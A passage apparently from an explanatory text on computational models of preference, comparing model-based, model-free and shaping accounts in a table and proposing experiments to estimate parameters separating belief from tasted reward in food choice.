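| Model-based learning | Yes | Needs an extra rule | Depends on whether the stored value is a belief | Needs an extra rule | Yes |
| Model-free learning | Only if an action led to the olive | No | Yes | No | A taste alone changes nothing |
| Dayan's shaping | Yes | No | Yes | No | Not modelled |
| Zhang's formula | Yes | No | Yes | No | No, it changes at once |

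Models in which belief drives choice cannot explain a preference that outlasts the belief, and models in which reward trains the agent directly cannot explain how a computer-generated profile could make someone want asparagus. The specification reproduces all five changes, but it has enough adjustable numbers to fit many other patterns. It also leaves out the instant attraction of the salt lever; to include it, *W* would need an added term for bodily state, like Zhang and colleagues' κ.

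Researchers could estimate *k* by changing only what people believe. In the table, the friend's recommendation raises *B* by 4 and *D* by 2, so *k* is 0.5. Researchers could also test whether *W* is needed by comparing people who have tasted an unfamiliar food with people who have only heard about it, matched on how much they expect to enjoy it and how sure they are. If those who had tasted it would work harder to get it, belief alone could not explain the difference. If both groups worked equally hard, adaptive utility would explain the result with fewer assumptions.
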